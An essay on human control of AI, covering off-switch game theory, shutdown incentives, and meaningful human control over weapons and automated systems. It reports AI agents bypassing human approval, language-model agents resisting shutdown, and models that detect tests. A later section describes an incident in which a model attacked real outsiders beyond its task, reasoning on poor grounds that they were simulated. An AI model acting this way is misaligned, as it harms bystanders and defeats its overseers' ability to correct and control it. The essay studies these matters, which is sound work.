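Ashby's law of requisite variety limits what a controller with few responses can achieve. Suppose a grower wants to keep a greenhouse at a steady temperature. There are 12 kinds of weather, and the roof vents have 3 positions: shut, half open and open. With the vents in any one position, each kind of weather produces a different temperature inside.

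The grower picks a vent position for each kind of weather. With 12 kinds of weather and only 3 positions, she must use at least one position for 4 or more kinds. Those kinds produce different temperatures because the vents are in the same position each time, so the greenhouse will have at least 4 different temperatures over the year. To hold a single temperature, she would need 12 positions. In general, if *D* is the number of disturbances and *R* is the number of responses, there are at least *D*/*R* outcomes.

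The result depends on different disturbances always leading to different outcomes when the response is the same. If shutting the vents produced the same temperature in six kinds of weather, the grower could manage with fewer positions. The law also gives only a minimum, and a grower who misreads the weather will do worse. It covers the number of outcomes but not their quality, so if tomatoes grow well at all 4 temperatures, the grower has all the control she needs.

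Ashby's law says that a controller needs enough different responses to match the disturbances it faces, which is one reason automation can increase control. Automatic vents with 12 positions could hold a greenhouse's temperature steady, giving the grower better control over it than she would have by working the vents by hand. But she would then have to control the automatic vents, and if they can fail in a dozen ways and she has only a reset button, she again has too few responses.

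The supervisor of an AI agent often has only buttons to approve, reject or stop, while the agent can go wrong in thousands of ways. The stop button is an exception to Ashby's assumption because it leads to roughly the same outcome, an agent that is off, whatever the fault was. One response can therefore deal with any number of faults. But stopping the agent also stops its useful work, and it does not undo what the agent has already done.

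### Would a machine leave its off switch alone?

A stop button is no help if the machine can bypass it. A machine that pursues a fixed goal generally has a reason to bypass it, because it cannot reach the goal once it is off. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) looked for conditions under which this reason would disappear. In their game, a robot considers a single act. It aims to do what is best for a human but is unsure how much the act is worth to her. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the act and wait for her to allow or veto it.

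Suppose a robot assigns a probability of 0.6 to an act being worth +10 to a human and 0.4 to it being worth −20. If the robot acts at once, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2. If it switches itself off, the value is 0. If it waits, and the human knows what the act is worth to her, she will allow it if it is worth +10 and veto it if it is worth −20, so the expected value is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, the highest of the three options.

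Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that this holds generally. If the human always chooses what is best for her, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the act might be either good or bad, even if it is nearly certain that the act is good. The human's decision gives the robot free information, which cannot make its choice worse on average. Such a robot could be extremely capable and do all its own planning, and still have a reason to keep its off switch working.

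Waiting makes sense, though, only if the human's decision depends on whether the act is good. If she vetoed by tossing a coin, waiting would be worth half of −2, or −1, and the robot would do better to switch itself off. If she makes the wrong choice with probability *e*, whether the act is good or bad, waiting is worth 6 − 14*e*. This stays above 0 until she is wrong about 43% of the time, a wide margin that exists because the robot is so unsure whether the act is good.

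A robot that is already confident about what a person wants gains little by asking first, so even a small chance of error can make asking the worse choice. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) gives the example of an assistant deciding whether to book a hotel for Alice. The assistant thinks the value to her is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90, so it is 90% sure that she will like the hotel. Booking at once has an expected value of 40. Asking first has an expected value of 0.9 × 45 = 40.5 if her answer is always right. If the error rate is above about 1.2%, the assistant does better to book without asking. Errors may arise because the assistant mishears Alice, or because she lies or deceives herself about what she wants.

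Neth's objection also applies when more is at stake than a hotel. The game was supposed to spare designers from specifying human preferences correctly, since the robot would always defer to the human. But if the human's answers can be wrong, whether the robot defers depends on its initial beliefs about those preferences, and these beliefs may be just as hard to get right. A robot confident enough in a plan to stop climate change might carry it out without asking, even if a side effect would be a permanently orange sky.

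Neth also questions whether every AI would value information. An agent that gives extra weight to the worst case may prefer not to ask, because the answer could mislead it. The proof also assumes that the robot is certain to update its beliefs exactly as probability theory requires, which is computationally intractable in general.

Deference to humans is not always desirable. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car's task is clear, the toddler's judgement is poor, and nobody would want the car to give the toddler an off switch. But the same reasoning would be dangerous if a car wrongly concluded that it could ignore an alarmed adult's judgement.

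An obvious remedy is to make robots less sure of themselves. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that making a robot more uncertain than the evidence warrants strengthens its incentive to wait but, past a certain point, reduces the value of what it does. The loss is greater when the robot has more actions to choose from. For example, an assistant that knew nothing about Alice's tastes would readily defer to her, but it would not know which hotel to suggest.

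### When the machine knows more than its supervisor

In the original game, the human knows everything relevant that the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) dropped this assumption in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* and found that an assistant may do best by bypassing even a perfectly rational human.

In one example, a woman wants an assistant to delete some files. Only she knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the assistant knows which version the code it has obtained is for. All four combinations are equally likely.

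| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| **Version 1.0** | +3 | −5 |
| **Version 2.0** | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits for approval, her best policy is to approve on version 2.0 and refuse on version 1.0, which gives an average payoff of 1. If the assistant instead runs old code at once and asks only about new code, the average rises to (3 − 1 + 0 + 5) / 4 = 1.75. The woman would choose this arrangement in advance, because in this game she and the assistant share the same payoff. She gives up a veto and gets more of what she wants, much as the bank did with its fraud software. But the calculation that favours bypassing her is correct only if the assistant's estimate of what she wants is correct.

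Giving a human more information does not reliably make an AI defer to them more. Garber and colleagues proved that an AI can always defer to a human who knows everything it knows. But in cases between that extreme and the one where the AI knows everything, informing the human better can make it optimal for the AI to defer less.

Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, describes a failure that leaves everybody worse off. A warehouse robot proposes to take an item quickly from a high shelf. Its sensors show that a bracket has partly collapsed and that the stack will probably fall, but the supervisor cannot see this. She thinks there is a 30% chance of a hazard. The retrieval is worth 430 to her if the shelf is sound and −840 if it is not, so her expected payoff is 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49, and she would approve the retrieval if the robot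 asked. Because asking carries a penalty of 100 and would not change her decision, the robot goes ahead without asking, even though it has the information to know that the retrieval is harmful.

The problem disappears if both sides understand that the robot asks only when it has found a danger. The request then works as a warning, and the supervisor stops the retrieval. Tong's result also depends on the robot having only two options, to go ahead or to ask. A robot that could withdraw its own proposal would avoid the accident without asking. The rules come from *The Oversight Game* (2025), a multi-step version in which the human cannot override the AI unless it asks. Under such rules, human control depends entirely on the AI asking when it should.

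Adding a second machine can also weaken human control, because agents that would each defer to a person on their own may not defer when they run together. In *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026) consider two agents that each run an advertising campaign under one marketing manager. Each agent expects its own campaign to do well and the other's to lose money. If the other agent is off, each does slightly better by asking the manager than by launching, with an expected value of 0.49 against 0.48. When both are running, they both launch without asking, because each agent expects that the manager might otherwise approve only the other's campaign. Agrawal and colleagues also proved that the problem does not arise if the value of running both campaigns is the sum of their separate values. Campaigns that share a budget or compete for the same customers rarely meet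 that condition.

*The Shutdown Problem* (Thornley, 2024) presents three theorems showing that agents that satisfy some innocuous-seeming conditions will often try to prevent or cause the pressing of their shutdown button, even when they lose something by doing so. A machine that causes its own shutdown is less alarming than one that resists it, but humans don't have good control over it either.

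These results all concern idealised agents that choose whatever has the highest expected value, or something close to it. Neth points out that nothing in the design of today's language models obviously corresponds to such a rule. The theorems therefore cannot establish whether a given model will defer. Experiments are more direct evidence, and Agrawal and colleagues cite several in which language-model agents resisted being turned off to finish a task, in some cases despite explicit instructions to allow shutdown.

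### Yampolskiy's case that full control is impossible

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argues more generally, in *On Controllability of AI* (2020), that people will not be able to control advanced AI fully, whatever design they choose. He illustrates four kinds of control with a self-driving car. Under explicit control, the car stops as soon as the passenger tells it to, even in the middle of a motorway. Under implicit control, it responds to the same order by pulling over at the first safe place. Under aligned control, it infers that the passenger probably needs a toilet and drives to the next rest stop. Under delegated control, the car doesn't wait for an order and takes the passenger to the gym, because it has calculated that exercise would be good for them.

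The passenger is safer in the later cases but has less control. For very capable systems, this brings back the single scale on which more autonomy means less human control. A machine that obeys every order literally is dangerous because people give bad orders, but one that corrects for bad orders makes some of the decisions itself. Yampolskiy thinks that no mixture of the four kinds of control provides both safety and full control.

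He adds an argument from logic. Suppose someone gives an explicitly controlled AI the order "Disobey!" If it obeys, it has disobeyed, and if it disobeys, it has done as it was told, so there is at least one order it cannot carry out. He also argues that people cannot fully predict, understand or verify a system more intelligent than they are, and that those who believe such a system is controllable should prove it.

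The argument from logic is sound but proves little. No soldier could follow that order either, and armies still control soldiers well enough to fight wars. Chin and colleagues define control in terms of plausible goals, so failing to achieve a contradiction is not a loss of control under their definition. The car example is stronger, though it presents the four kinds of control as mutually exclusive. A car could normally look for a safe place to stop and also have a lever that brakes immediately.

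A person can control a system without predicting each of its actions. A beginner cannot predict a chess program's moves, or she would play as well as it does, but she can predict that it will win, and she can close the program. To keep control, she needs to predict whether it will stick to playing chess. The difficulty of verifying a system's behavior is a more serious obstacle. No general procedure can determine how every possible program will behave. Engineers can work within this limit by running only programs whose important properties they have proved, but nobody can yet prove much about what large neural networks will do in open-ended use.

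The best reply comes from Amo Alonso and Pavone, who point out that engineers in the mid-twentieth century learned to run jet engines and chemical plants that they could not fully describe mathematically. The engineers measured a few important quantities and corrected them continuously. Amo Alonso and Pavone propose treating generative models the same way, as systems whose state changes at several speeds, from the processing inside the network to the model's exchanges with the outside world. Automatic controllers at each level would keep the model's behaviour within set bounds without retraining it. If this worked, a system could be highly autonomous and poorly understood but still under control.

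Feedback control of AI models is more a programme of research than a finished method. Amo Alonso and Pavone acknowledge that current models can act in ways their designers did not intend and cannot prevent, and they cite tests in which models took actions their operators had not approved. Feedback control also depends on accurate measurements. A jet engine's temperature is the same whether or not anyone is reading the gauge, but Chin and colleagues note that Meta's safety policy is concerned with models that can tell when someone is monitoring or testing them and adapt their behaviour. A model with that ability could defeat feedback control in a way that no engine could.

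Yampolskiy's conclusion may therefore be right as stated, since people rarely have full control over anything complicated, but the practical question is how much control is enough. Chin and colleagues mention replies from both sides. Lee holds that people never had control and so cannot lose it, while Vacek holds that they should aim for limited but considerable control. Vacek's standard is closer to the one people apply to other powerful technologies.

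According to Amo Alonso and Pavone, the US Department of Commerce ordered a major AI laboratory in June 2026 to disable two of its flagship models after evidence of a potential jailbreak. The laboratory had apparently fallen short of that standard by not making every harmful state unreachable, but the order made sense only because the models could still be switched off.

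## What makes human control meaningful?

One view is that people need enough control over a system to be morally responsible for what it does. Writers on AI call this meaningful human control, a phrase they took from a dispute about weapons. By 2013 the British government had promised Parliament that people would always control the operation of its weapon systems. Article 36, a British organisation that campaigns on weapons law, welcomed the promise but found it ambiguous. Its *Killer Robots* (2013) argued that international law should require meaningful human control over each individual attack. The organisation's director warned in IBTimes UK's *Rage Against The Machines* that Britain risked "sleepwalking into an acceptance of fully autonomous weapons" unless the government explained what it meant by control.

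Diplomats took up the phrase "meaningful human control" quickly, partly because it was vague. *Filling the Empty Box*, from the European Society of International Law (ESIL), credits its "constructive ambiguity", which let states discuss human control without first agreeing where automation ends and autonomy begins. However, *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*, from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), notes that people soon dropped the words "individual attacks", which left it unclear what humans were supposed to control. For example, an official who approves a weapon after years of testing has some control over the weapon, but no control over what it hits in a particular attack.

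States have agreed that people must remain responsible for decisions to use lethal force. Amoroso and Tamburrini write in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* that the consensus goes no further, and that even those who want a rule on meaningful human control disagree about what it should require.

The latest attempt to write such a rule was in Geneva in November 2026, at a review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Every decision needed consensus, so any of the treaty's 128 member states could block it. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reports that a clear majority initially backed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. At about two o'clock on the final morning, the draft still committed states to "negotiate" an instrument that included prohibitions and restrictions. By half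 past three, after Russian objections, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" and the prohibitions and restrictions had been removed.

States now have two years to produce an instrument but have not settled its legal force. The conference president said in The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) that the process should work out which weapons the law forbids and which it can regulate. Løvold expects little from the process, so he thinks states serious about binding rules will have to pursue them elsewhere. In either case, negotiators still have no agreed definition of "meaningful human control".

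### A button and a light

Roff and Moyes (2016), in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons*, a briefing for diplomats, trace the idea of meaningful human control to two premises. The first is that a machine that applies force without any human control is unacceptable. The second is that a person who presses "fire" because a computer prompts them to, without understanding the situation, does not have control in any substantial sense. The second premise is more demanding, because a manufacturer could satisfy the first by adding a button.

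Suppose a soldier in a bunker presses a button to fire a battery of missiles whenever a light goes on. The missiles would not fire without him, but he cannot see the target, does not know what turns the light on, and has only two seconds to react. If an engineer replaced him with a wire from the light to the launcher, the same missiles would hit the same targets. He may control whether the battery fires at all, but he does not control whether it hits only enemy forces, which is the goal that matters.

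The image of someone pushing a button by reflex comes from the defence analysts Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre. Their 2015 paper, *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, concludes that operators must make informed, conscious decisions and know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that the attack is lawful. Developers must also have designed and tested the weapon so that trained operators can control it effectively. The soldier in the bunker does not meet the first two requirements, even if his missiles work perfectly.

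It would also be unfair to blame him if the missiles hit a school. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) points out that criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity, so a court might well refuse to convict him. If nobody else can fairly be blamed for the harm the system caused, there is a responsibility gap.

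A person can control a weapon without pulling the trigger every time. An essay from the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law argues that meaningful human control has always been about processes and rules that people create and govern, not direct physical control. Wood's case of the anti-tank weapon that nobody can call back fits this view. The commander who chose the field, the time and the sensors doesn't press anything when the weapon fires, but he has more control over whom it kills than the soldier with the button.

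Horowitz and Scharre's list is a good checklist, but words such as "informed" and "sufficient" don't specify how much a commander has to know, or about what. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven looked for an answer in the philosophy of free will, where philosophers have long asked when a person is responsible for something with a long chain of causes.

### Guidance control

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, like Battaglia, start from compatibilism, and they do so for a practical reason. Some philosophers believe that responsibility depends on a special human power to escape causation. If they are right, handing a decision to a machine might automatically destroy responsibility. Others believe that nobody is ever responsible for anything, in which case there would be no responsibility to preserve. Compatibilism leaves room to ask which ways of handing over a decision keep people responsible.

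The version they use comes from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who argued in 1998 that people are responsible for an action if they have *guidance control* over it. This means that the process leading to the action must respond to reasons and must be the person's own.

A man with agoraphobia sees someone lying hurt in the street outside his house. He knows he could safely help and ought to, but his phobia keeps him indoors. The process behind his behaviour does not respond to a strong reason even though he recognises it, so he has an excuse. His neighbour also stays in, because she is watching a film. She has no excuse, because her decision-making does respond to reasons. She would have gone out if the injured person had been her son, or if a policeman had knocked and asked for help.

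Fischer and Ravizza require only moderate responsiveness, which means that the process has to respond to strong reasons in a broad enough range of circumstances, but not in all of them. The circumstances can be imaginary because they reveal a property of the process that was actually at work, much as a glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it.

The second part, ownership, rules out people who act because of brainwashing or manipulation. Their behaviour may respond well to reasons, but the reasons are somebody else's. In this theory, to own a decision-making process, a person has to believe, on appropriate evidence, that her choices affect the world and that others may fairly praise or blame her for the effects. A woman who settles an important matter by tossing a coin owns the result and cannot blame the coin, because she knew it was random.

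The coin example resembles the use of AI, since the woman has handed a decision to a device and remains answerable for it. Fischer and Ravizza focused mainly on what happens inside one person's head. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend their theory by treating the machine as part of the process through which people act, and they cite philosophers who think that human minds extend into tools. They probably don't need that claim. When a general acts through a missile, we can accept that we should examine how both respond to reasons without believing that the missile is part of the general's mind.

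### Tracking

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven draw on Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge to explain what it means for a machine to respond to reasons. In one example, a woman watching a Wimbledon final between Federer and Nadal leaves to make coffee. When she comes back, she sees Federer serving for the match and switches off, sure that he has won. But rain has stopped play, and the BBC is showing the previous year's final, which Federer also won. When play resumes, he wins this year's final too. Her belief is true and she has good grounds for it, but she does not know that he has won, because she would have believed it even if he had lost.

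Nozick therefore held that a belief counts as knowledge only if it *tracks* the truth. For a sensor that is supposed to detect whether children are near a target, this gives two conditions:

If there were no children, the sensor would not report any.

If there were children, the sensor would report them.

A military system must also act on what it detects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven therefore require it to track both the relevant facts and the relevant human moral reasons, so that its behaviour would change if either changed. A weapon that counted the children correctly and then fired would be tracking the facts but not the moral reasons.

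Their example of a tracking failure is an image classifier trained to tell wolves from huskies. Most of the wolves in its training pictures were standing on snow and the huskies were not, so the classifier learned to detect snow. It appeared to work flawlessly, but it would have labeled a husky on snow as a wolf.

Testing the classifier on a thousand more pictures of the same kind would not have exposed this. Accuracy measures how often a system is right in the situations its testers sampled, while tracking concerns what it would do in others, especially those where the feature it relies on is present without the feature that matters, or the reverse. To find out, someone has to guess which feature the classifier relies on and then change only that feature.

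Tracking only has to be reliable enough for the system's purpose, so a system that deals in probabilities can qualify. The standard varies with the setting. A care robot should respond more readily to a user's distress than a robot that works in a shop. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven add that designers can sometimes improve tracking by changing the surroundings. A driverless car that handles cyclists badly may be under meaningful human control on a road where separate lanes keep cyclists away from it.

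A system under meaningful human control can still do terrible things. If a commander carries out an unlawful attack with a weapon she knows cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians, the weapon's behavior matches her intentions and reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven count this as meaningful human control, and she is guilty because she had it. Their definition requires a system to respond to human reasons but doesn't specify whose, so people can accept the definition and still disagree about whether a particular system meets it.

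### The AISI incident

An incident in July 2026 gave researchers an unusual chance to test whether an AI system tracks a moral reason. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had set several models a cybersecurity challenge. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes nine of the ten to the company's model Mythos 5, which was run 43 times. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access, and the model's usual cybersecurity safeguards were off. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to attack a software maintainer who had nothing to do with the test. According to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), no real-world harm resulted.

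Mythos 5 had described the people it was attacking as "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. This suggests an innocent explanation, that the model tracked the reason but got the facts wrong. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this by replaying the run with different information. On long tasks, a model periodically summarises its earlier work and continues from the summary. The researchers took a summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test and that the internet was real. They then either let the model continue, with a program imitating the internet, or asked it about the maintainer and the limits of its task.

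With about four added facts, Mythos 5 said more often than not, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person and was outside its task. But the added facts did not change how often it attacked, and even with all 16 it attacked in every replay.

This is a clear failure of tracking, and the innocent explanation doesn't account for it. Mythos 5 could identify the relevant fact and explain why it mattered, but it behaved the same whether or not the fact was present. It resembles the man with agoraphobia, who knows he should go outside but doesn't.

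The comparison is imperfect, because he knows what he ought to do while he is standing at the door, whereas Mythos 5 gave its judgement in a separate branch of the replay, in answer to a question. Nothing shows that it had reached the same judgement while it was attacking. Järviniemi and colleagues also ran the replays on other models, and found that between 11% and 57% of the runs in which a model attacked contained explicit reasoning about harm to real people. The model's written reasoning in the other runs never mentioned such harm.

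When Mythos 5 did consider whether the maintainer was real, it often concluded on poor grounds that the maintainer was not. For example, it concluded that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers keep such files. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, and every one they found in the models' answers favoured the conclusion that the target was simulated. Mythos 5 used these arguments more often than the same company's less capable models did, so a lack of ability is an unlikely cause. The researchers call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that it results from training that rewards finishing tasks, but they acknowledge that their evidence for the cause is indirect.

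Mythos 5 may have recognised a reason and failed to act on it, or it may have recognised the reason only when asked. Tracking fails in both cases, because behaviour that should have changed did not, but the difference matters a great deal for fixing the problem. If the model never considers the harm, prompting it to do so before each risky step might be enough. If it considers the harm and goes ahead, it would answer the same prompt correctly and then attack anyway. In either case, a developer who judged Mythos 5 by its answers about right and wrong would have badly overestimated how well it behaves.

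Telling the model not to attack worked better than giving it the facts. When Järviniemi and colleagues added this instruction to the summary, on top of the 16 other additions, the model attacked in only 3 of 25 replays. That is somewhat reassuring, although three attacks despite a direct prohibition is still a poor record. The result also suggests that Mythos 5 responded much more to the prohibition than to the reason for it. If a model refrains from an attack only when someone has specifically forbidden it, people are protected only from the attacks its operators thought to forbid.

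Järviniemi and colleagues also tested how often eight models would attempt an attack on an outsider in 100 other simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 did so in 60% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%, and four other models in between 0.3% and 8%. GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 5.5 never did, but the wolf classifier shows why a clean record is not enough to establish that a model is safe. GPT-5.5 mostly gave practical obstacles as its reason for stopping, so it might attack if the obstacles were smaller. Opus 5.5 mostly gave the right reason, that an attack would be harmful or outside its task. However, Anthropic's newer models also suspected much more often that they were taking a test of their alignment, meaning whether they act as people intend. Opus 5.5 may therefore have been responding to signs of a test, as the classifier responded to snow, and Järviniemi and colleagues say they cannot tell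 whether it was.

All of these experiments used simulated cybersecurity challenges, so they provide little evidence about how the models behave in other kinds of work. The replays also pose a problem because a model that thinks its target is simulated is correct. The researchers left GPT-6 Astra out of the replays for this reason. The problem is less serious for Mythos 5, which generally said that the maintainer was real once it had enough of the added facts, but its answers to questions may not reveal everything that influenced its behaviour.

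The tracking condition also applies to the whole arrangement of people and machines. AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving the research systems and contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. The arrangement therefore tracked the reason not to attack outsiders, but only after the agents had acted.

### Tracing

A system could track every relevant reason even if no one understood the system or accepted responsibility for it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven therefore add a second condition, *tracing*, which they develop from Fischer and Ravizza's idea of ownership.

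A drunk driver who hits a cyclist may have been unable to drive any better at that moment. We still blame him because he was sober when he decided to drink and knew he would be driving home. His responsibility traces back to that earlier choice. If somebody had secretly drugged his tea, that person would be responsible instead.

Responsibility for what an AI system does usually has to be traced through many people. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss an airline pilot, who normally defers to an automatic collision-avoidance system when two planes come dangerously close, though she can override it. She has no time to inspect the system at that point, so her duty is to check beforehand, or have others check, that it will let her do what she ought to do. She relies on engineers, inspectors and mechanics for the checks she cannot do herself. If the system fails through no fault of hers, responsibility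 may trace back to one of them. The designers also have a duty to build the system so that users can check it without undue difficulty.

For a system to meet the tracing condition, at least one person involved in designing or using it must understand, or be in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also understand, or be in a position to understand, that others may legitimately hold her responsible for those effects.

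For control to be meaningful, the same person has to understand what the system can do and accept responsibility for its use. Suppose the programmers of a weapon know its limits very well but think that its use is the army's business. The commanders accept responsibility for its use, but poor training has led them to overestimate what it can do. The necessary knowledge and sense of responsibility exist, but no single person has both. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven regard this as a responsibility gap, even though nobody has acted maliciously or lost the ability to switch the weapon off.

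Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also disagree on this point with the legal scholar Mark Roorda, who argued that commanders keep enough control over autonomous weapons if they follow NATO's existing procedures for choosing targets. They agree with him that a person need not be present at the moment of attack, but they doubt that commanders could make the assessments the procedures would require, even if a rule made them responsible for doing so. They cite Dan Saxon, a former war-crimes prosecutor, on what a general would have to consider before launching such a weapon. His list includes the weapon's accuracy and explosive power, whether it can comply with the law in that particular place, whether her staff could deactivate it at once, whether the enemy could take over its software, and how well its operators are trained.

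Tracing is meant to prevent harm as well as to find someone to blame afterwards. A person who knows what a system can do and that she will have to answer for it has the means and a motive to step in early. The phrase "in a position to understand" weakens this preventive effect somewhat. A general who never opened the manual was in a position to understand the weapon, so we can fairly blame her, but she was no more likely to prevent the accident than someone who had no manual.

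The AISI incident probably meets the tracing condition, although it clearly fails the tracking condition at the level of the model. The test was meant to find out what the models could do, so nobody could have fully known this in advance. But a team that gives an agent with hacking skills open access to the internet can understand that it might reach outsiders, and AISI investigated and published what had happened. Meeting one condition therefore neither guarantees nor replaces meeting the other.

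### Four properties to design for

Knowing that a product must track human moral reasons does not tell an engineer how to build it. In *Meaningful human control*, Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021) propose four properties that engineers can work towards. They developed these by brainstorming across several disciplines, and they illustrate them with two invented cases instead of testing them on real products. In the first case, a car drives itself while its driver supervises. In the second, a hiring program scores the words, tone of voice and facial expressions in applicants' recorded video answers. The employer sets a pass mark, and neither the employer nor the applicants can see how the program reached a score.

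The first property is an explicit *moral operational design domain*. Car engineers use the term "operational design domain" for the conditions in which an automated car can function, such as certain roads and weather. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues want designers to add the conditions in which a system ought to function. People can use a hammer to injure someone, but that is not an acceptable use. Designers therefore have to find out which moral reasons are at stake, for example through interviews and workshops with the people affected. These reasons may conflict. In hiring, the employer may want to reduce discrimination and handle more applicants, while the applicants want a say in how they present themselves.

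Engineers must then keep the system inside the domain. Some limits are fairly easy to build in, such as a geofence that stops a drone leaving an area, or software that prevents a pilot from flying an aircraft beyond its safe limits. Moral limits are much harder to build in because people disagree about them and they are hard to measure. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues accept that the boundary will stay blurred, and want people to judge when a system should cross it and whether to use AI there at all. In AISI's test, the target was specified, but the agents had open internet access and nothing physically confined them to that target.

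The second property is that the people and the machine have compatible representations of the task, their surroundings and each other's abilities. If a driver believes the car is steering but the car's software leaves steering to the driver, neither will steer. Engineers have to decide what information the people and the machine each need, and how much. A car may need only a pedestrian's position and direction, or it may also need estimates of her age and intended destination. In hiring, everyone involved needs roughly the same idea of what competence means, which is difficult for qualities such as creativity. Engineers also have to check the system's assumptions about people against evidence. For instance, a program that infers what people want from their actions will make mistakes if it assumes they always act rationally.

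The third property concerns whether the people responsible can do anything. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues adopt a rule from earlier work on human–machine systems, which one can write as

responsibility ≤ authority ≤ ability

Nobody should be responsible for more than they have the authority to control, or have authority over more than they are able to control. Many arrangements with a human in charge break this rule. A driver may have full authority to take the wheel, but if the car alerts her a second before a crash, or if years of automated driving have eroded her skills, her ability to control the car falls far short of that authority. A manager who only signs off on a program's list of candidates has the authority to reject it, but not the knowledge to do so sensibly. Engineers should therefore measure what people can do in the time available, then give them more time, information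 or training, or take some of the responsibility off them.

The fourth property makes tracing open to inspection by outsiders. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues ask for links in both directions between what the machine does and what people decided. Anyone who makes a decision with moral consequences should know at the time that they are responsible for it, even if a machine will carry it out. It should also be easy to identify afterwards which human decisions led to any given outcome. For an engineer, this means recording who made each important choice about the system's design and use, and why.

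Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues concede that this may ask for more than the original tracing condition, which required only that a suitable person exist. The extra demand seems justified, because people harmed by the system gain little from there being a responsible person if nobody can identify them. Suppose the hiring program rejects a good applicant because she speaks in a flat voice. The program learned what a good employee sounds like from videos of the company's current staff and their performance reviews. With a proper record, she could find out who chose those videos, who decided that tone of voice should count and who set the pass mark, and ask each of them to defend the choice.

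## Whose reasons must an AI system follow?

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account allows a system to be under meaningful human control even when it doesn't follow its operator's reasons. Suppose a call-centre worker wants to waive a late fee for a customer whose husband has just died, but the billing program blocks the waiver because the company allows none. The program follows the employer's reasons instead of the worker's. It may still be under meaningful human control if a manager understands it and accepts responsibility for what it does. The account also allows control for bad ends, as when a commander knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon.

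This matters most for affected persons, such as the customer, who neither own nor operate the system. *What is meaningful human control?*, from TU Delft, the Dutch university where much of this theory originated, introduces the idea with examples of such people: a job applicant misjudged by a hiring algorithm, and people trying to flee a terrorist attack when the price of an Uber ride soars. But when it gives examples of who should be able to take responsibility, it lists users, designers and developers, and the applicant is none of these. If only the reasons of those three groups count, a system can be under good human control and still treat the applicant badly.

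### Near and distant reasons

A single movement of a car can have many reasons. A driver steers right to leave the motorway, leaves the motorway to get home, and wants to get home early so that she works well the next day. In *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2019) rank such reasons by how closely they influence what the system does. Near reasons, such as a wish to steer right or overtake, are simple and usually come just before the movement. Plans are more distant, and a society's laws and values are more distant still.

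Only the order of reasons on the scale matters. A decision on Earth to steer a vehicle on Mars away from a crater may take 14 minutes to have an effect, but it is still closer to the vehicle's movement than the plan for the whole trip. The scale also helps to identify who could be in control, because different people tend to hold reasons at different distances. Drivers hold most of the near ones, and governments express distant ones through laws.

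Mecacci and Santoni de Sio apply the scale to a 2016 crash in which a Tesla on Autopilot hit a lorry crossing its path and the Tesla's driver died. The car responded well to his near reasons. It drove itself because he had let it, and it would have slowed down if he had braked. But he intended to arrive safely, and the car could not act on that. It failed to detect the lorry, and when he did not react to its warnings, it did not slow down and stop in the emergency lane. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio conclude that more automation can sometimes give people more meaningful control, which is further evidence against putting autonomy and control at opposite ends of one scale.

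They suggest two rules that a car could follow when reasons conflict. It acts on a reason only if that reason does not conflict with a more distant one, and among the reasons that remain, it acts on the nearest. Suppose a driver wants to overtake on a bend where the law forbids it. The car stays in its lane because her wish conflicts with the law, but it keeps driving her home because that plan conflicts with nothing.

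Two hypothetical cases show how far a car might go in overriding its driver. Lucy is driving home in thick fog and does not see a wrecked car in her lane. Her car takes over and steers round it, because her wish to drive straight on conflicts with her plan to get home safely. John reaches the same wreck and knows he ought to help, but tries to drive off because he is tired. His car disables the wheel and pedals, pulls over, and tells him to put on a safety vest and go and help. It gives the duty to rescue people priority over his plan to get home because the duty is the more distant reason.

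Lucy's car overrides her to serve her own goal, while John's car overrides him to serve other people's goals. In effect, whoever built the duty to rescue into the car, rather than John, controls whether he helps crash victims, though this may be justified.

The two rules assume that a more distant reason is more important, which is often false. Suppose the driver wants to overtake because her father is having a heart attack and she is driving him to hospital. The traffic law forbids overtaking, while the value of saving a life, which is more distant still, favours it. The rules do not make clear whether the law can still stop her. And if a government banned its critics from the city centre, cars that followed these rules would not take them there.

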